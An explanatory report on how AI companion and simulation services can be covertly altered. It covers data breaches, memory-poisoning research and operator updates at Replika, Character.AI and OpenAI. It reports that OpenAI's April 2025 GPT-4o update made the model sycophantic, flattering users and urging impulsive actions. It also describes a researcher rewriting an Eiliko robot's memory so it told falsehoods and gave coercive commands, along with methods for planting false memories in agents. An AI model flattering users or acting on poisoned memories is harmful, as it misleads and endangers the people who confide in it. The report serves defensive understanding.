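# Hacking and covert alteration of AI companion and simulation services, and the role of software updates

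## How companion and simulation services are built and updated

AI companion services offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant, with a lasting persona and a memory of past conversations. Simulation services imitate a particular character or person, including people who have died. The operators of either kind of service, or attackers who hack it, can change how it behaves without telling users. They can do this through a software update or by editing a database, the AI model's written instructions or the setting that selects the model. The last three methods install nothing new on the user's phone.

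Replika and Character.AI are among the best-known companion services. Names for simulations of the dead include deadbots, griefbots and digital ghosts. *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) lists social media posts, emails, text messages, photos, videos and voice recordings as the material used to build them. *Designing Conversations with the Dead* (2026) describes Project December, which people have used to talk with a model trained on a dead relative's texts, and HereAfter AI, which lets family members ask questions and hear answers in their relative's recorded voice.

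The operator is the company, or sometimes the single person, that runs the service and decides what changes in it. A covert alteration is a change in the service's behavior that users do not hear about, whoever makes it. Tampering is narrower and means a change made without the operator's authorization. For example, an operator who makes a companion colder without telling users has altered it covertly but has not tampered with it.

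### The path of one message

A companion app holds very little of the companion. It displays a name and a picture, sends the user's messages to the operator's server and shows the replies. Replika's *Privacy Policy* mentions syncing a user's history across devices, which works because the company keeps the history on its own servers.

The server identifies the account, stores the message and may screen it. Replika runs automated systems that look for signs of a crisis, and filters that limit what the companion says. A filter can change a character even when its persona, memory and model stay the same. For example, if the operator blocks a topic, the companion starts to avoid it.

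Next the server fetches the companion's persona and any stored information about the sister. *Mikasa* (2026), a paper on a companion modeled on Japanese fan culture, describes storing personality traits, relationships and lasting preferences in an ordinary database. During a conversation, the software selects the entries closest to it in meaning and inserts them into the text sent to the model. Mikasa's user can browse, add and delete entries in a memory tab. Anyone else with write access to such a database could do the same, and the model could not distinguish a false entry about the sister from a true one.

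Some services routinely rewrite the persona. *AI YOU Town* (2026) describes a service that builds digital twins of its users. It stores a record of each twin's identity, speaking style, inferred values, boundaries and recent commitments, and a separate component rewrites that record every ten turns by default. This is meant to stop drift, since language models in long conversations tend to contradict what they said earlier. *AUGUSTUS* (2025) reproduces a prompt in which the persona is part of the model's instructions, and the model has one command to append to it and another to replace parts of it. A hostile edit would be hard to detect in a stored persona that changes this often by design.

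The server then assembles the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's words. A sample prompt in *Memory-Driven Role-Playing* (2026) consists of a character's long-term memory, an instruction to treat it as a stable persona, and an instruction not to mention being an AI. The prompt is written in ordinary prose, and editing it requires neither programming skill nor access to the model. The next reply can reflect the change.

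The server often connects to the model through a gateway, which is software that passes messages between an app and one or more AI models. Duke University runs a gateway and in 2026 introduced duke-current, a model name that is not tied to a particular model. Applications request duke-current, and the university directs those requests to a capable model, switching models as older ones are retired. The application's code stays the same when the model changes. Duke's gateway does not serve companions, but a companion operator can use the same method, and its users would get only as much notice of a model change as the operator chose to give.

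A companion service generates its replies with a trained model, which is stored as a file of numbers called weights. The service's operator often does not own the weights. Replika, for example, takes steps to remove identifying details from conversation data, then sends it to outside providers whose models generate the replies. It lists five contractual duties for those providers, including a ban on training their own models with the data. All five concern data protection, and none requires a provider to give notice when a model changes.

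One companion can also run on several models at once. Lu, Liu and colleagues tested this on users of the Chai companion platform in *Blending Is All You Need* (2024). The software picked one of three fairly small models at random for each reply, with equal probability. Each model received the conversation so far, including the other two models' replies, so it picked up some of their style. Over a 30-day test, the mixture kept users engaged better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 did. Those models are now far out of date, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A shared conversation history can keep a character consistent even when the model changes from one reply to the next.

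The table sets out who can change each layer. The speeds are rough and assume that the change is ready to go.

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What the user might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| App on the phone | The operator, through an app store; anyone who gets the user to install a doctored copy | Hours to days, because each phone has to install it | A new version number, sometimes release notes |
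| Web page | The operator; an intruder on the web server | At the next page load | Nothing, unless the layout changes |
| Server and filters | The operator's staff; an intruder; in some setups the hosting company | Minutes | New refusals, missing features |
| Persona and memory | The operator's staff; the service's own memory software; in some services the user; an intruder with write access | Seconds | A wrong or missing memory |
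| System prompt | Staff with editing rights; an intruder with their login | Seconds to minutes | A different tone, different topics |
| Gateway | The operator; the gateway's maker, through an update; an intruder | Minutes | Usually nothing beyond a change of tone |
| Model weights | The model provider, or the operator if it runs its own model; an intruder who reaches the stored file | Minutes to swap, days or weeks to retrain | A different tone, perhaps a new model name |

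Only the first row involves an installation. The other changes happen on machines the user doesn't control, so the user can't refuse them. Keeping an old version of the app gives little protection, because it still connects to the changed server.

Such changes are harder to recognize when the service looks the same to the user. OpenAI explains in *What to expect when models change*, a help page for its general assistant ChatGPT, that it regularly retires models, that tone or style may change, and that earlier conversations can carry over to the new model. When a companion service does the same, the user talks to a different model with a familiar name and memories. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Character.AI moved existing chats to a new model that spring. Character.AI announced the change, but an unannounced one would take the same technical steps.

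Users may not be able to tell whether a service has been altered by comparing their experiences. Operators run trials in which different groups of users get different models, as Chai did, so two people can truthfully report different behavior on the same day. Replies also vary by chance, so one odd answer is weak evidence that someone has altered the service.

### Reading and changing

Many reports about companion services concern someone reading data rather than changing how the companions behave. *Meet the developers cashing in on AI intimacy* (The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2026) describes a clear example, Seewa AI, a site that Noé Campo built alone in three weeks. The site assured its nearly 400 users that all conversations were encrypted, but Campo could open every chat and every uploaded photo. His reading did not change the companions.

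Being able to read users' chats does not always mean being able to alter the companion, or the reverse. A thief with a copy of last month's database can read everything in it but cannot use it to change the companion's replies, while a person with the login for the system prompt can change every reply and may never see a chat. An administrator's account often allows both, so a break-in may well give both kinds of access. Each still needs separate proof, because a leak of chats does not show that anyone altered the companion, nor does strange behavior show that chats were leaked.

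However, someone who has read a user's chats can use what that person has confided, and the subjects that would move them, to write a false memory or a new instruction tailored to them.

Encryption protects a message on its way to the server and can protect the stored copy. In the usual design, however, the model needs readable text to answer, so the operator's systems and those of any outside model provider hold the message unencrypted at that point. Attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running, is one attempt to reduce this exposure.

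### Who could alter a service

An outside attacker needs write access to one of the layers, which a stolen password or a flaw in the server's software can provide. The attacker can instead persuade users to install a doctored app.

In a supply chain attack, someone attacks a supplier's software to reach those who use it. Replika relies on AI model providers, on cloud and GPU hosts in the United States, Canada and the European Union, and on an analytics company. These suppliers are not equally dangerous, because the model providers handle the conversation itself, while Replika configures its analytics to exclude the content of conversations. The danger depends on where a supplier's product runs, since even a small software component inside the operator's server may be able to reach far more than its task requires.

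An employee who edits the system prompt without permission is tampering with the service, even if they already had access and didn't need to break in. Larger companies can require a colleague to approve such edits, but a one-person operation like Seewa AI cannot.

The operator can alter its own service without breaking in. Security measures against tampering don't stop these changes because they are authorized by definition, and the operator has commercial reasons to make some of them. Campo told The Bureau of Investigative Journalism that he had built a system to email users who had gone quiet for several days, with a line that picks up their last conversation. He gave the example "I miss you, is your boss still annoying you?"

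Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company's statement of 2 December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the consumer platform with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration. The purchase includes the brand, website, apps and AI models, along with adult users' accounts, characters and chat histories, but not the accounts of users under 18. A court hearing on the sale is set for 7 and 8 December, and the company expects the sale to close at the end of the month.

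Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reported that the buyer was formed on 13 November, that Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret, and that the judge made naming the backer a condition of the auction. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Attorneys general from 42 states had moved to block the sale because of children's data.

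Character.AI says the transfer would let users keep their characters "without interruption", which would benefit people who would otherwise lose them. It would also change who controls nearly every layer in the table, with no visible break in the conversation. Users of smaller services may learn even less. OpenCharacter, which has 100,000 users by its developer's count, was sold to a buyer that The Bureau of Investigative Journalism describes only as undisclosed.

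### What a patch can do

A patch is an update meant to fix a fault, often a security flaw. If it works, it fixes the fault on the machines that install it.

A published security fix shows attackers where the flaw was. They compare the old version with the new one, find the lines that changed and work back to the mistake, which is still there on every machine that has not updated. This used to take specialists days or weeks. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, gave an Anthropic model 18 patches to the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, and it built eight working attacks, the first in just under an hour. Companion services also run on published software, such as databases, web servers and gateways, and attackers can compare versions of those in the same way. If an operator makes a repair only in its own private server code, outsiders have nothing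 to compare.

A patch can itself carry an attack. Suppliers build, sign and publish new versions through an automated release pipeline. If an intruder gets into that pipeline, the customers who update most promptly are the first to install the intruder's code. Updating at once, as is usually advised, therefore carries a risk. A cooldown, which is a set waiting time before installing a newly published version, gives some protection against poisoned updates but leaves known flaws unpatched for longer.

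### Hashes and digital signatures

A hash is one tool for checking that an update is the file it should be. It is a short fingerprint computed from the file. Under SHA-256, a widely used method, the word "hello" produces 64 characters that begin 2cf24dba, while "Hello" with a capital produces 64 that begin 185f8db3. A hundred-megabyte app also produces 64 characters, and changing a single letter anywhere in it produces a different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

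A hash alone does not show where a file came from, because an attacker who replaces the file on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a secret key approved exactly this file. *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing* (Cooper, Feldman and Witte, 2018), a bulletin from the US standards institute NIST, divides the work among a developer who submits the software, a signer who guards the secret key, and a verifier, such as a phone's operating system. The signer uses the secret key to sign the file's hash. The verifier computes the hash again and checks it against the signature with a matching public key, which can confirm signatures but cannot make them.

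If someone swaps a companion app's update file on its way to the phone, the phone computes a different hash, the signature no longer matches and the installation fails. But if an intruder adds code to the source before release, the signer signs the altered version in good faith and the phone installs it. Cooper and colleagues list the signing of unauthorized or malicious code among the threats to a signing system, along with theft of the secret key. They note that a signer may require two or more trusted people to approve a request, which makes the intrusion harder. Even then, the signature shows who approved the file, not that the file is harmless. An operator can also validly sign a version that contains something users would object to.

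Signatures of this kind cover software releases. A system prompt that an employee edits on the server is usually unsigned, and even if the operator signs its prompts internally, the user's phone can't check them because it receives only the reply.

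## Break-ins and leaks at companion apps, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, outsiders have read or copied private data from at least six companion services. One was the maker of the Eiliko toy robot, where a security researcher also changed what a reporter's robot said, as a demonstration. The other cases concern reading and copying, and the published accounts rarely make clear whether the same security flaw would have let someone change the companions too.

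### Confirmed thefts

In September 2024 a hacker broke into Muah.ai, which offered "uncensored" companions for sexual role-play, and copied a database of users' prompts. *Muah.AI Data Breach* (2024), an entry in Have I Been Pwned's public register of leaked accounts, reports 1.9 million email addresses and describes the prompts as instructions for AI images. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* also describes chatbot prompts, many of them attempts to create characters for role-play of child abuse. The prompts were linked to email addresses, many of which appeared to contain users' real names.

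The hacker told 404 Media that Muah.ai was "a handful of open-source projects duct-taped together" and that finding vulnerabilities had not taken long. The site had promised customers encrypted communication, according to Malwarebytes' *AI girlfriend site breached, user fantasies stolen* (2024), but the hacker could read the stored prompts. The site's administrator blamed competitors in the "uncensored AI industry". On 11 October Malwarebytes added that extortionists were reportedly using the data, though it did not yet know whether they were relying on information about people's activity on the site or only on the leaked addresses.

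A break-in at Cuties AI, another sexual companion service, exposed 144,000 email addresses along with display names, image prompts and links to the resulting pictures. The data then appeared on a hacking forum. Have I Been Pwned's *Cuties AI Data Breach* (2026) dates the break-in to March 2026 in its text but to March 2025 in its summary box. If the summary box is right, the data was stolen a year before the entry appeared on 31 March 2026.

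My Lovely AI's data leaked in April 2026. Have I Been Pwned's *My Lovely AI Data Breach* (2026) lists about 106,300 accounts. Help Net Security's *113,000 explicit prompts from AI girlfriend platform exposed* reports that nearly 70,000 of the 113,000 prompts can be linked to a user ID, and that the files seem to include content moderation reports. According to heise online's *Data leak at pornographic AI platform MyLovely.ai*, the 2.1-gigabyte collection was available on a darknet forum, labeled "JSON Leak". JSON is a text format that apps and servers use to exchange data, so the label could mean that the thief collected the server's responses to an app rather than copying the whole database, though it is weak evidence either way.

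In all three cases the data turned up outside the company, which proves the theft. The published accounts do not identify the flaw that led to any of the thefts.

### Data left open

Other companies left data open to anyone, and researchers found it before any known theft. Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, two companion apps from the Hong Kong company Imagime Interactive, passed their messages through a Kafka broker, a server that carries streams of data between the parts of a service. The broker had no password or other access control. BetaNews' *AI girlfriend apps leaked millions of intimate conversations and images* reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found more than 43 million messages and over 600,000 images and videos there, from over 400,000 users. They found no names or email addresses but did find IP addresses and device identifiers, which someone could match against other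 leaks.

According to heise online's *Intimate conversations with AI chatbots were visible to everyone*, the server was publicly accessible from the end of August to mid-September 2025 and was closed because of a warning from Cybernews. Nobody has confirmed a theft, but search engines for internet-connected devices had already indexed the server, so strangers could easily find it. Google's app store had also stopped offering Chattee, and the developer told Android users to install it from outside the store, which makes it easier for attackers to pass off an altered copy as the real app.

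302.ai is an intermediary rather than a companion app. Customers use it to reach models from several providers, and some companies run their own chatbots on it. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private Chats* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Cybernews researchers found 17.6 million files in a 302.ai storage area on Microsoft's cloud that anyone could open. The files included more than 144,000 chat logs, some from the customer support chatbot of a sex doll manufacturer. The researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had downloaded the files, which went offline after they contacted 302.ai. A companion service that sends its messages through such an intermediary depends on the intermediary's storage settings as well as its own, and its users may never have heard of the intermediary.

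Chat & Ask AI is also a general chatbot app, but the data it exposed was closer to a companion's persona. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* reports that a researcher who goes by Harry could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users. The developer, Codeway, had misconfigured Firebase, a Google platform that many apps use for storage. Each user's file included the name the user had given the chatbot, its configuration and the model behind it. Codeway fixed the error within hours of Harry's report on 20 January 2026, according to Hackread's *Firebase Misconfiguration Exposes 300M Messages From Chat & Ask AI Users*. Harry tested 200 iOS apps for the same mistake and found it in 103.

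### When a hole allows changes

An attacker can change a companion through a security hole like these only if they have write access and the service uses what they wrote when it produces a reply. The table applies both conditions to the cases above. Its answers are inferences from how such systems usually work, because the public accounts describe only reading and copying data.

| Service | Could an outsider have written to it? | Would the companion have changed? |
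|---|---|---|
| Muah.ai | Unknown | Probably, if the database also held the instructions the companions were running on |
| Cuties AI, My Lovely AI | Unknown | Unknown; the leaked files are mostly image prompts and account details |
| Chattee Chat, GiMe Chat | Probably; without access rules, Kafka normally accepts messages from any program that can connect | Possibly, through false messages in a live chat |
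| 302.ai | Unknown; files that anyone can read are not always files that anyone can replace | Only if a customer's chatbot reads old logs back as memory |
| Chat & Ask AI | Unknown; Firebase has separate rules for reading and writing | Probably, since the files held each chatbot's name and configuration |

The open server also contained authentication tokens for Chattee and GiMe users, the codes a service uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. According to BetaNews, someone could have used them to hijack accounts or take in-app funds. If a service lets users edit their companion's memory or personality, a hijacker could do the same, one account at a time, and the operator would see the edits as the user's own.

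### Flaws inside Android companion apps

Oversecured, a company that sells automated security scanning for mobile apps, examined 17 Android apps for flaws and published its results in March 2026. SecurityBrief UK's *AI girlfriend apps exposed private chats in security audit* (2026) reports 14 critical and 311 high-severity flaws in total. Oversecured found a possible route to users' stored conversations in ten of the apps, and in six of those a critical flaw could expose the conversations directly.

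The study comes from Oversecured, a security vendor that benefits if the problem looks large. Oversecured did not name the apps, because the flaws were still unpatched, so outsiders cannot easily check its findings. The number of users is also uncertain. SecurityBrief UK reports that more than 150 million people use the services, while Biometric Update's *Aura breach and AI companion app flaws sharpen privacy fears* gives 150 million installs. One person can install several of these apps, or the same app on several phones, so the number of people is probably smaller than the number of installs.

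Two of the flaws are relevant to altering a companion. In one app with more than 10 million installs, the developer left an OpenAI token and a private key for Google's cloud in the app's code. These are passwords that programs use, and anyone who downloaded the app could unpack it and copy them. Oversecured's *That AI You Confide in May Be an Open Book* (2026) calls this app a productivity chatbot, so it may not strictly be a companion. The token let strangers use OpenAI's models at the developer's expense, which would not change anyone else's chatbot. The cloud key gave access to the developer's invoicing system. Oversecured warns that it could also have given access to conversation histories if the developer kept them in the same cloud project, but does not report finding any there.

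If a companion's persona and memory were in that project and the key allowed writing, a stranger could have edited them for every user at once. An app update that removes such a key would not prevent this, because the old version still contains it and attackers can keep a copy. The developer has to cancel the key, which may break parts of the app for anyone still on the old version.

The other flaw was in a multi-voice companion app for Android that also had more than 10 million downloads. The app let any other app on the same phone open its chat window and pass in web code, which the window then ran. A malicious app could read the conversation, insert false messages into it or steal the user's session token.

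A false message inserted this way might exist only on that phone. The companion's stored persona would be unchanged, and the operator could inspect its servers without finding anything wrong. The user would still have read the message as coming from the companion. A stolen session token would also let the attacker into the user's account on the server. An ordinary app update would fix this flaw.

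An app with more than 50 million installs had a weakness in the component that displays its advertisements. A malicious advert could have used the weakness to search the tables that held users' conversations. The reported danger was that an attacker could read the conversations, not that they could change them. SecurityBrief UK likens the weakness to a supply chain risk.

### The altered memory of an Eiliko robot

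Energize Lab markets Eiliko, a small toy robot with Wi-Fi and a language model, as a companion. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarizes The Verge's investigation of the robot's security. The researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

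A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes, and Azdoufal had the complete transcript within minutes. Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot called the reporter Martha and said that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It insisted that the Earth was flat, and when the reporter cited a teacher, it replied that the teacher was wrong. *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé* (Boero, 2026) also reports that the researcher hijacked the robot's personality remotely.

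Some safeguards still worked. The robot warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided the reporter's question about whether vaccines cause autism. In a later test, though, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. A companion with a false memory can therefore pass an ordinary safety check, because the check may cover only subjects that the attacker had not altered.

Azdoufal said an attacker could make similar changes to the whole fleet at once. The published demonstration covers one robot, so the wider claim is based on his judgment of his access.

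The stored profiles would have helped such an attacker choose what to write. The service analyzed conversations and recorded what it inferred about each person. One profile described a 52-year-old customer service worker who "has difficulty trusting family members" and "currently feels isolated". An attacker who read this profile and edited the robot's memory could have made the robot encourage that distrust.

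### How a false memory changes later conversations

Suppose an attacker adds the entry "The user's sister has said she wants no more contact" to a companion's memory. The entry has no effect until the user mentions the sister, perhaps weeks later, when the software retrieves it and the companion answers as if it were true. Because no new version of the software has been released, checking for a changed hash would not reveal the edit. If the memory software later summarizes that conversation, it may store the falsehood a second time, and deleting the original entry would no longer be enough.

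*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) attributes the persistence of such attacks on AI agents to the way agents keep memory entries across sessions and retrieve them without checking where they came from. In tests on two agents, attacks succeeded about 50% of the time on average. They worked better on agents that read and wrote memory more freely, which is a concern for companions because their appeal depends on remembering a great deal.

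An attacker may not need access to the database. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) placed instructions in documents and web pages that an assistant would read for a user, to make it store a false memory about the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of cases. When an assistant later retrieved the false memory, it took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model.

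*A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the second of those figures counts only cases in which an earlier step had already worked, so it is not the success rate of the whole attack. For example, if the assistant stored nearly every false memory but retrieved only half of them when they mattered, the whole attack would succeed roughly 30 to 45% of the time.

The newest evidence suggests that a long history gives some protection. *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark from November 2026, filled five memory systems with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before attacking them. False entries still affected later tasks in four of the five, but less often than when the memory started out empty, because they had to compete with genuine entries for retrieval. In the fifth system, Letta, they no longer affected later tasks, although Letta had been the most affected in the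 earlier test. The attack also made three of the systems worse at recalling genuine history, which a companion's user might notice as forgetfulness.

All of these experiments used general assistants or agents, and they often measured whether the software took a harmful action, such as sending data to an attacker. The same mechanism applies to companions, but the percentages may differ. A companion that someone has talked to every day for two years has far more than 50 sessions in its memory, which should dilute a single false entry further. Dilution would not help if the attacker edited the persona in a service that sends the whole persona to the model with every message, because the model would receive the edit every time.

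Developers can make these attacks harder by recording where each memory entry came from and limiting what entries from untrusted origins can do. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) tested such a defense against reproductions of four published attacks. It blocked all 1,152 attempts, while attacks on agents without it succeeded in 38% of cases, and it did not make the agents worse at ordinary tasks. One attack tried to send data to an outside address, and the defense blocked it because the address came from an untrusted source. A rule about actions might not stop a companion from telling someone their parents are dead, because the companion would not be sending data anywhere. The operator would also have to keep doubtful entries out of the conversation or mark them as doubtful for the model.

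### No known case of a secretly rewritten persona

As of early December 2026, no outsider is publicly known to have broken into a companion service and secretly rewritten a companion's persona. The Eiliko demonstration, which comes closest, shows that the attack works on a product people were using.

The lack of a known case is some evidence against crude, large-scale changes, because users would post within hours if thousands of companions began to insist that the Earth was flat. It is much weaker evidence against small changes to a few companions. Data thefts become public because thieves sell or publish what they took, and services like Have I Been Pwned then collect it. A person who quietly edits one companion's memory has nothing to publish, and the user may attribute the difference to an update, since operators change their services so often.

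Few researchers have looked for covert alteration. Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, identified 489 companion apps and worked through 30 of them as an ordinary user would. They say they did not assess server security or vulnerabilities in the models, and a persona could be altered in either place without the change showing in the interface. Oversecured looked for flaws in the apps rather than for signs that anyone had exploited them.

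The operator is best placed to find out whether someone has changed a persona or memory, if it records every change and who made it. Energize Lab has not answered questions about the Eiliko exposure, according to TechSpot, so the owners of its robots cannot know whether someone else had the same access before Azdoufal did.

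## Updates by the operator at Replika, OpenAI and Character.AI

Operators themselves made the best-documented changes to how companions behave. Replika's operator made its companions refuse erotic conversation in 2023, and OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering in 2025. Neither company announced its change. These changes were not tampering, unlike the unauthorized edits to the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

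### Replika's update of February 2023

Luka, which runs Replika, used to let paying subscribers engage in erotic role-play with their companions. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data immediately, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Luka had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual revenue. According to The Decoder's *Replika's chatbot dilemma shows why people shouldn't trust companies with their feelings*, the authority saw no way for Replika to check ages, since new users gave only a name, an email address and a gender.

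At about the same time, Luka removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, not only in Italy. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) report in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* that the company did not alert users to the change. Companions that had taken part in erotic role-play now answered with lines like "let's change the subject."

Tong's March 2023 Reuters report, *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?*, describes Travis Butterworth, who had talked to a companion called Lily Rose for three years and was "married" to it in the app. Early in February it began to rebuff him. Over the following weeks it sometimes briefly behaved as it had before, then turned cold again, and he guessed that Luka was changing the code. De Freitas and colleagues note that Luka may have adjusted its filters several times after the first update. That would fit his account, but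 so would ordinary variation in a model's replies.

Other users said the filter also interrupted non-erotic conversations. Some who had never paid for access to the feature said their companions' personalities had changed. Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines.

The filter may not have been the only cause. According to The Decoder, Replika had switched from a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 to a model based on the older GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Replika's developer said this let it add features faster and control the model better. Users see only that the replies have changed, so they cannot tell a new filter from a new model.

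Eugenia Kuyda, Luka's chief executive, confirmed the new filters and gave safety and ethics as the reasons. She denied that the Italian order or investor pressure played any part, and said the work had begun long before the order. But De Freitas and colleagues describe the removal as a response to the order. Both accounts could be partly right, since an order can speed up a change a company had already planned. Luka's internal records could show whether that happened, but outsiders know only the dates of the order and the change.

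Kuyda and her critics also disagreed about what users had paid for. She told Reuters that Luka had "never promised any adult content." Artem Rodichev, Replika's former head of AI, said sexual role-play was part of the business model and that the company put more emphasis on it after seeing that it brought in subscriptions. Users collected Replika advertisements that promised flirting and role-play.

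On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let people who had signed up before 1 February go back to their original companions, including erotic role-play. It could do this because it could still run the old version. Kuyda had said in February that the company did not yet see how to make the experience both unfiltered and safe for everyone. Restoring it only for older accounts was a compromise between that concern and the distress of existing users.

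### What the update did to users

De Freitas and colleagues first measured how attached users were to their Replika companions. The 101 users they recruited on Reddit rated their companion, on average, above a close friend for closeness, support and satisfaction, but below a close family member. Another 120 users rated, out of 100, how much they would mourn various losses. The average was 64 for Replika, 47 for a favorite brand and 75 for a pet. Kuyda's company helped distribute the second survey through its official channels, and both surveys probably reached more devoted users than casual ones.

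To study the update itself, the researchers collected 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Reddit's Replika forums from January and February 2023 and classified the posts' tone with software. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before 3 February to 141 a day afterward. Positive posts also rose, from 24 to 60 a day, because the forums had become much busier.

The share of negative posts is therefore a better measure. It rose by 11 percentage points on an average day, while over the same weeks of 2022 it fell by one point. The difference between the two years was 1.84 standard deviations, and researchers usually call anything above 0.8 large. After another Replika update, in June 2023, the share of negative posts fell by four points, so users did not dislike every update.

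Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321.

These figures describe only people who chose to post, and users who noticed nothing had little reason to. The researchers also dated the update to 3 February, the day of the Italian order, so alarm about a ban could explain part of the rise. A manual check makes that less likely to be the main explanation. Of 100 posts the software labeled sad, 60 linked the sadness to changes in the companion, and 40 of the 100 linked it to losing the companion altogether.

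The researchers then ran two experiments with users of various companion apps. They described an update for each person to imagine and asked how much the person would mourn the original companion.

| Experiment | Imagined update | Average mourning, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 320 people | The companion behaves as before | 8.5 |
| 320 people | It behaves as before, and users may return to the old version | 16.2 |
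| 320 people | It turns cold and rejects the user | 50.6 |
| 320 people | It turns cold, and users may return to the old version | 39.0 |
| 302 people | The companion behaves as before | 13.9 |
| 302 people | It understands language and emotion better | 21.4 |
| 302 people | It talks with over 8,000 other users at once and is in love with over 600 of them | 40.0 |

De Freitas and colleagues attribute the pattern to "identity discontinuity", the sense that the companion is no longer the same one. In their statistical model, coldness raised mourning by about 31 points through this sense. The researchers assigned coldness at random but could not do the same for identity discontinuity, so the evidence that coldness causes mourning is stronger than the evidence that identity discontinuity explains the effect.

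The option to return to the old version reduced mourning for a cold companion by 12 points, or 0.44 standard deviations, but mourning remained far higher than for an unchanged companion. When the companion had not changed, the same option almost doubled mourning, from a low level. The researchers suggest that the option made people suspect a hidden difference.

Improving only the companion's language skills also made people feel that it was less like the original. They rated identity discontinuity at 46 out of 100, compared with 18 when nothing changed. An operator that upgrades its model may therefore distress users with a change that its engineers consider harmless.

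The researchers told participants exactly what had changed, so the experiments measure reactions to a known change. Users first have to notice a covert alteration, and some never will.

### Character.AI users' complaints in June 2024

In late June 2024, users of Character.AI began complaining that their characters had lost their personalities. 404 Media's *‘No Bot is Themselves Anymore’* quotes a woman who talked to several versions of Astarion, a character from the game *Baldur's Gate*. She said that around 22 June they became "interchangeable", remembered only the last message or two, and got stuck repeating phrases such as "can I ask you a question". Another user's chatbot version of a video game fighter would no longer fight.

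A Character.AI spokesperson replied that the company had not made "any major changes". They added that it was always testing small adjustments to features, so some users might have encountered a test version that behaved differently.

Both sides could have been telling the truth, since a change the company considered minor could have made some users' characters much duller. The woman with the Astarions also said that the preceding weeks had been among her best on the service. Perhaps she had been in a trial of something better that then ended.

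The users could not prove that anything had changed. Their old chats showed only how a character had answered particular messages at particular points in a story, and replies vary by chance anyway. A fair comparison would require sending the same messages many times before and after the suspected date, as outside tests for silent model changes do. Few people prepare such a test before they suspect a change.

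An operator can record which version each account receives, but in its reply to 404 Media, the company did not say whether the people complaining had been in a test or what it had been testing. Without such records, users had to take its denial on trust.

Character.AI had been in a similar dispute before. Tong reported in March 2023 that the company had recently removed pornographic content from its app, but a spokesperson said it had never supported such content.

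The reaction in 2024 was milder than the one at Replika. Users who spoke to 404 Media called the change boring or a bummer, and two said it had not affected their mental health much. They had mostly lost a good storytelling partner, while many of Replika's users had lost a romantic partner.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT is a general assistant, but people also confide in it. In April 2025, when about 500 million people used it each week, an OpenAI update made the GPT-4o model sycophantic. The model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how the update got through the company's checks.

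OpenAI adjusts its models partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's responses and training makes higher-scoring kinds of response more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

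OpenAI's update did well in standard tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the small number of users who got it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could stop a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that the updated model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They were concerned about its tone and style, and did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against the good test results and released the update.

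The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The edit could reach users sooner because it changed only the model's instructions.

Afterward OpenAI made several changes to its release checks:

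- Problems with a model's behavior, including its personality, can now block a release even when A/B tests look good.
- Tests for sycophancy become part of the release process.
- Testers' impressions count for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give feedback.

OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that its release notes had said too little. It promised to announce even subtle updates. An earlier, shorter statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed an excessive focus on short-term feedback.

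This is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders cannot inspect the test results. But the company had little to gain from admitting that it overrode its testers, which makes that admission more credible.

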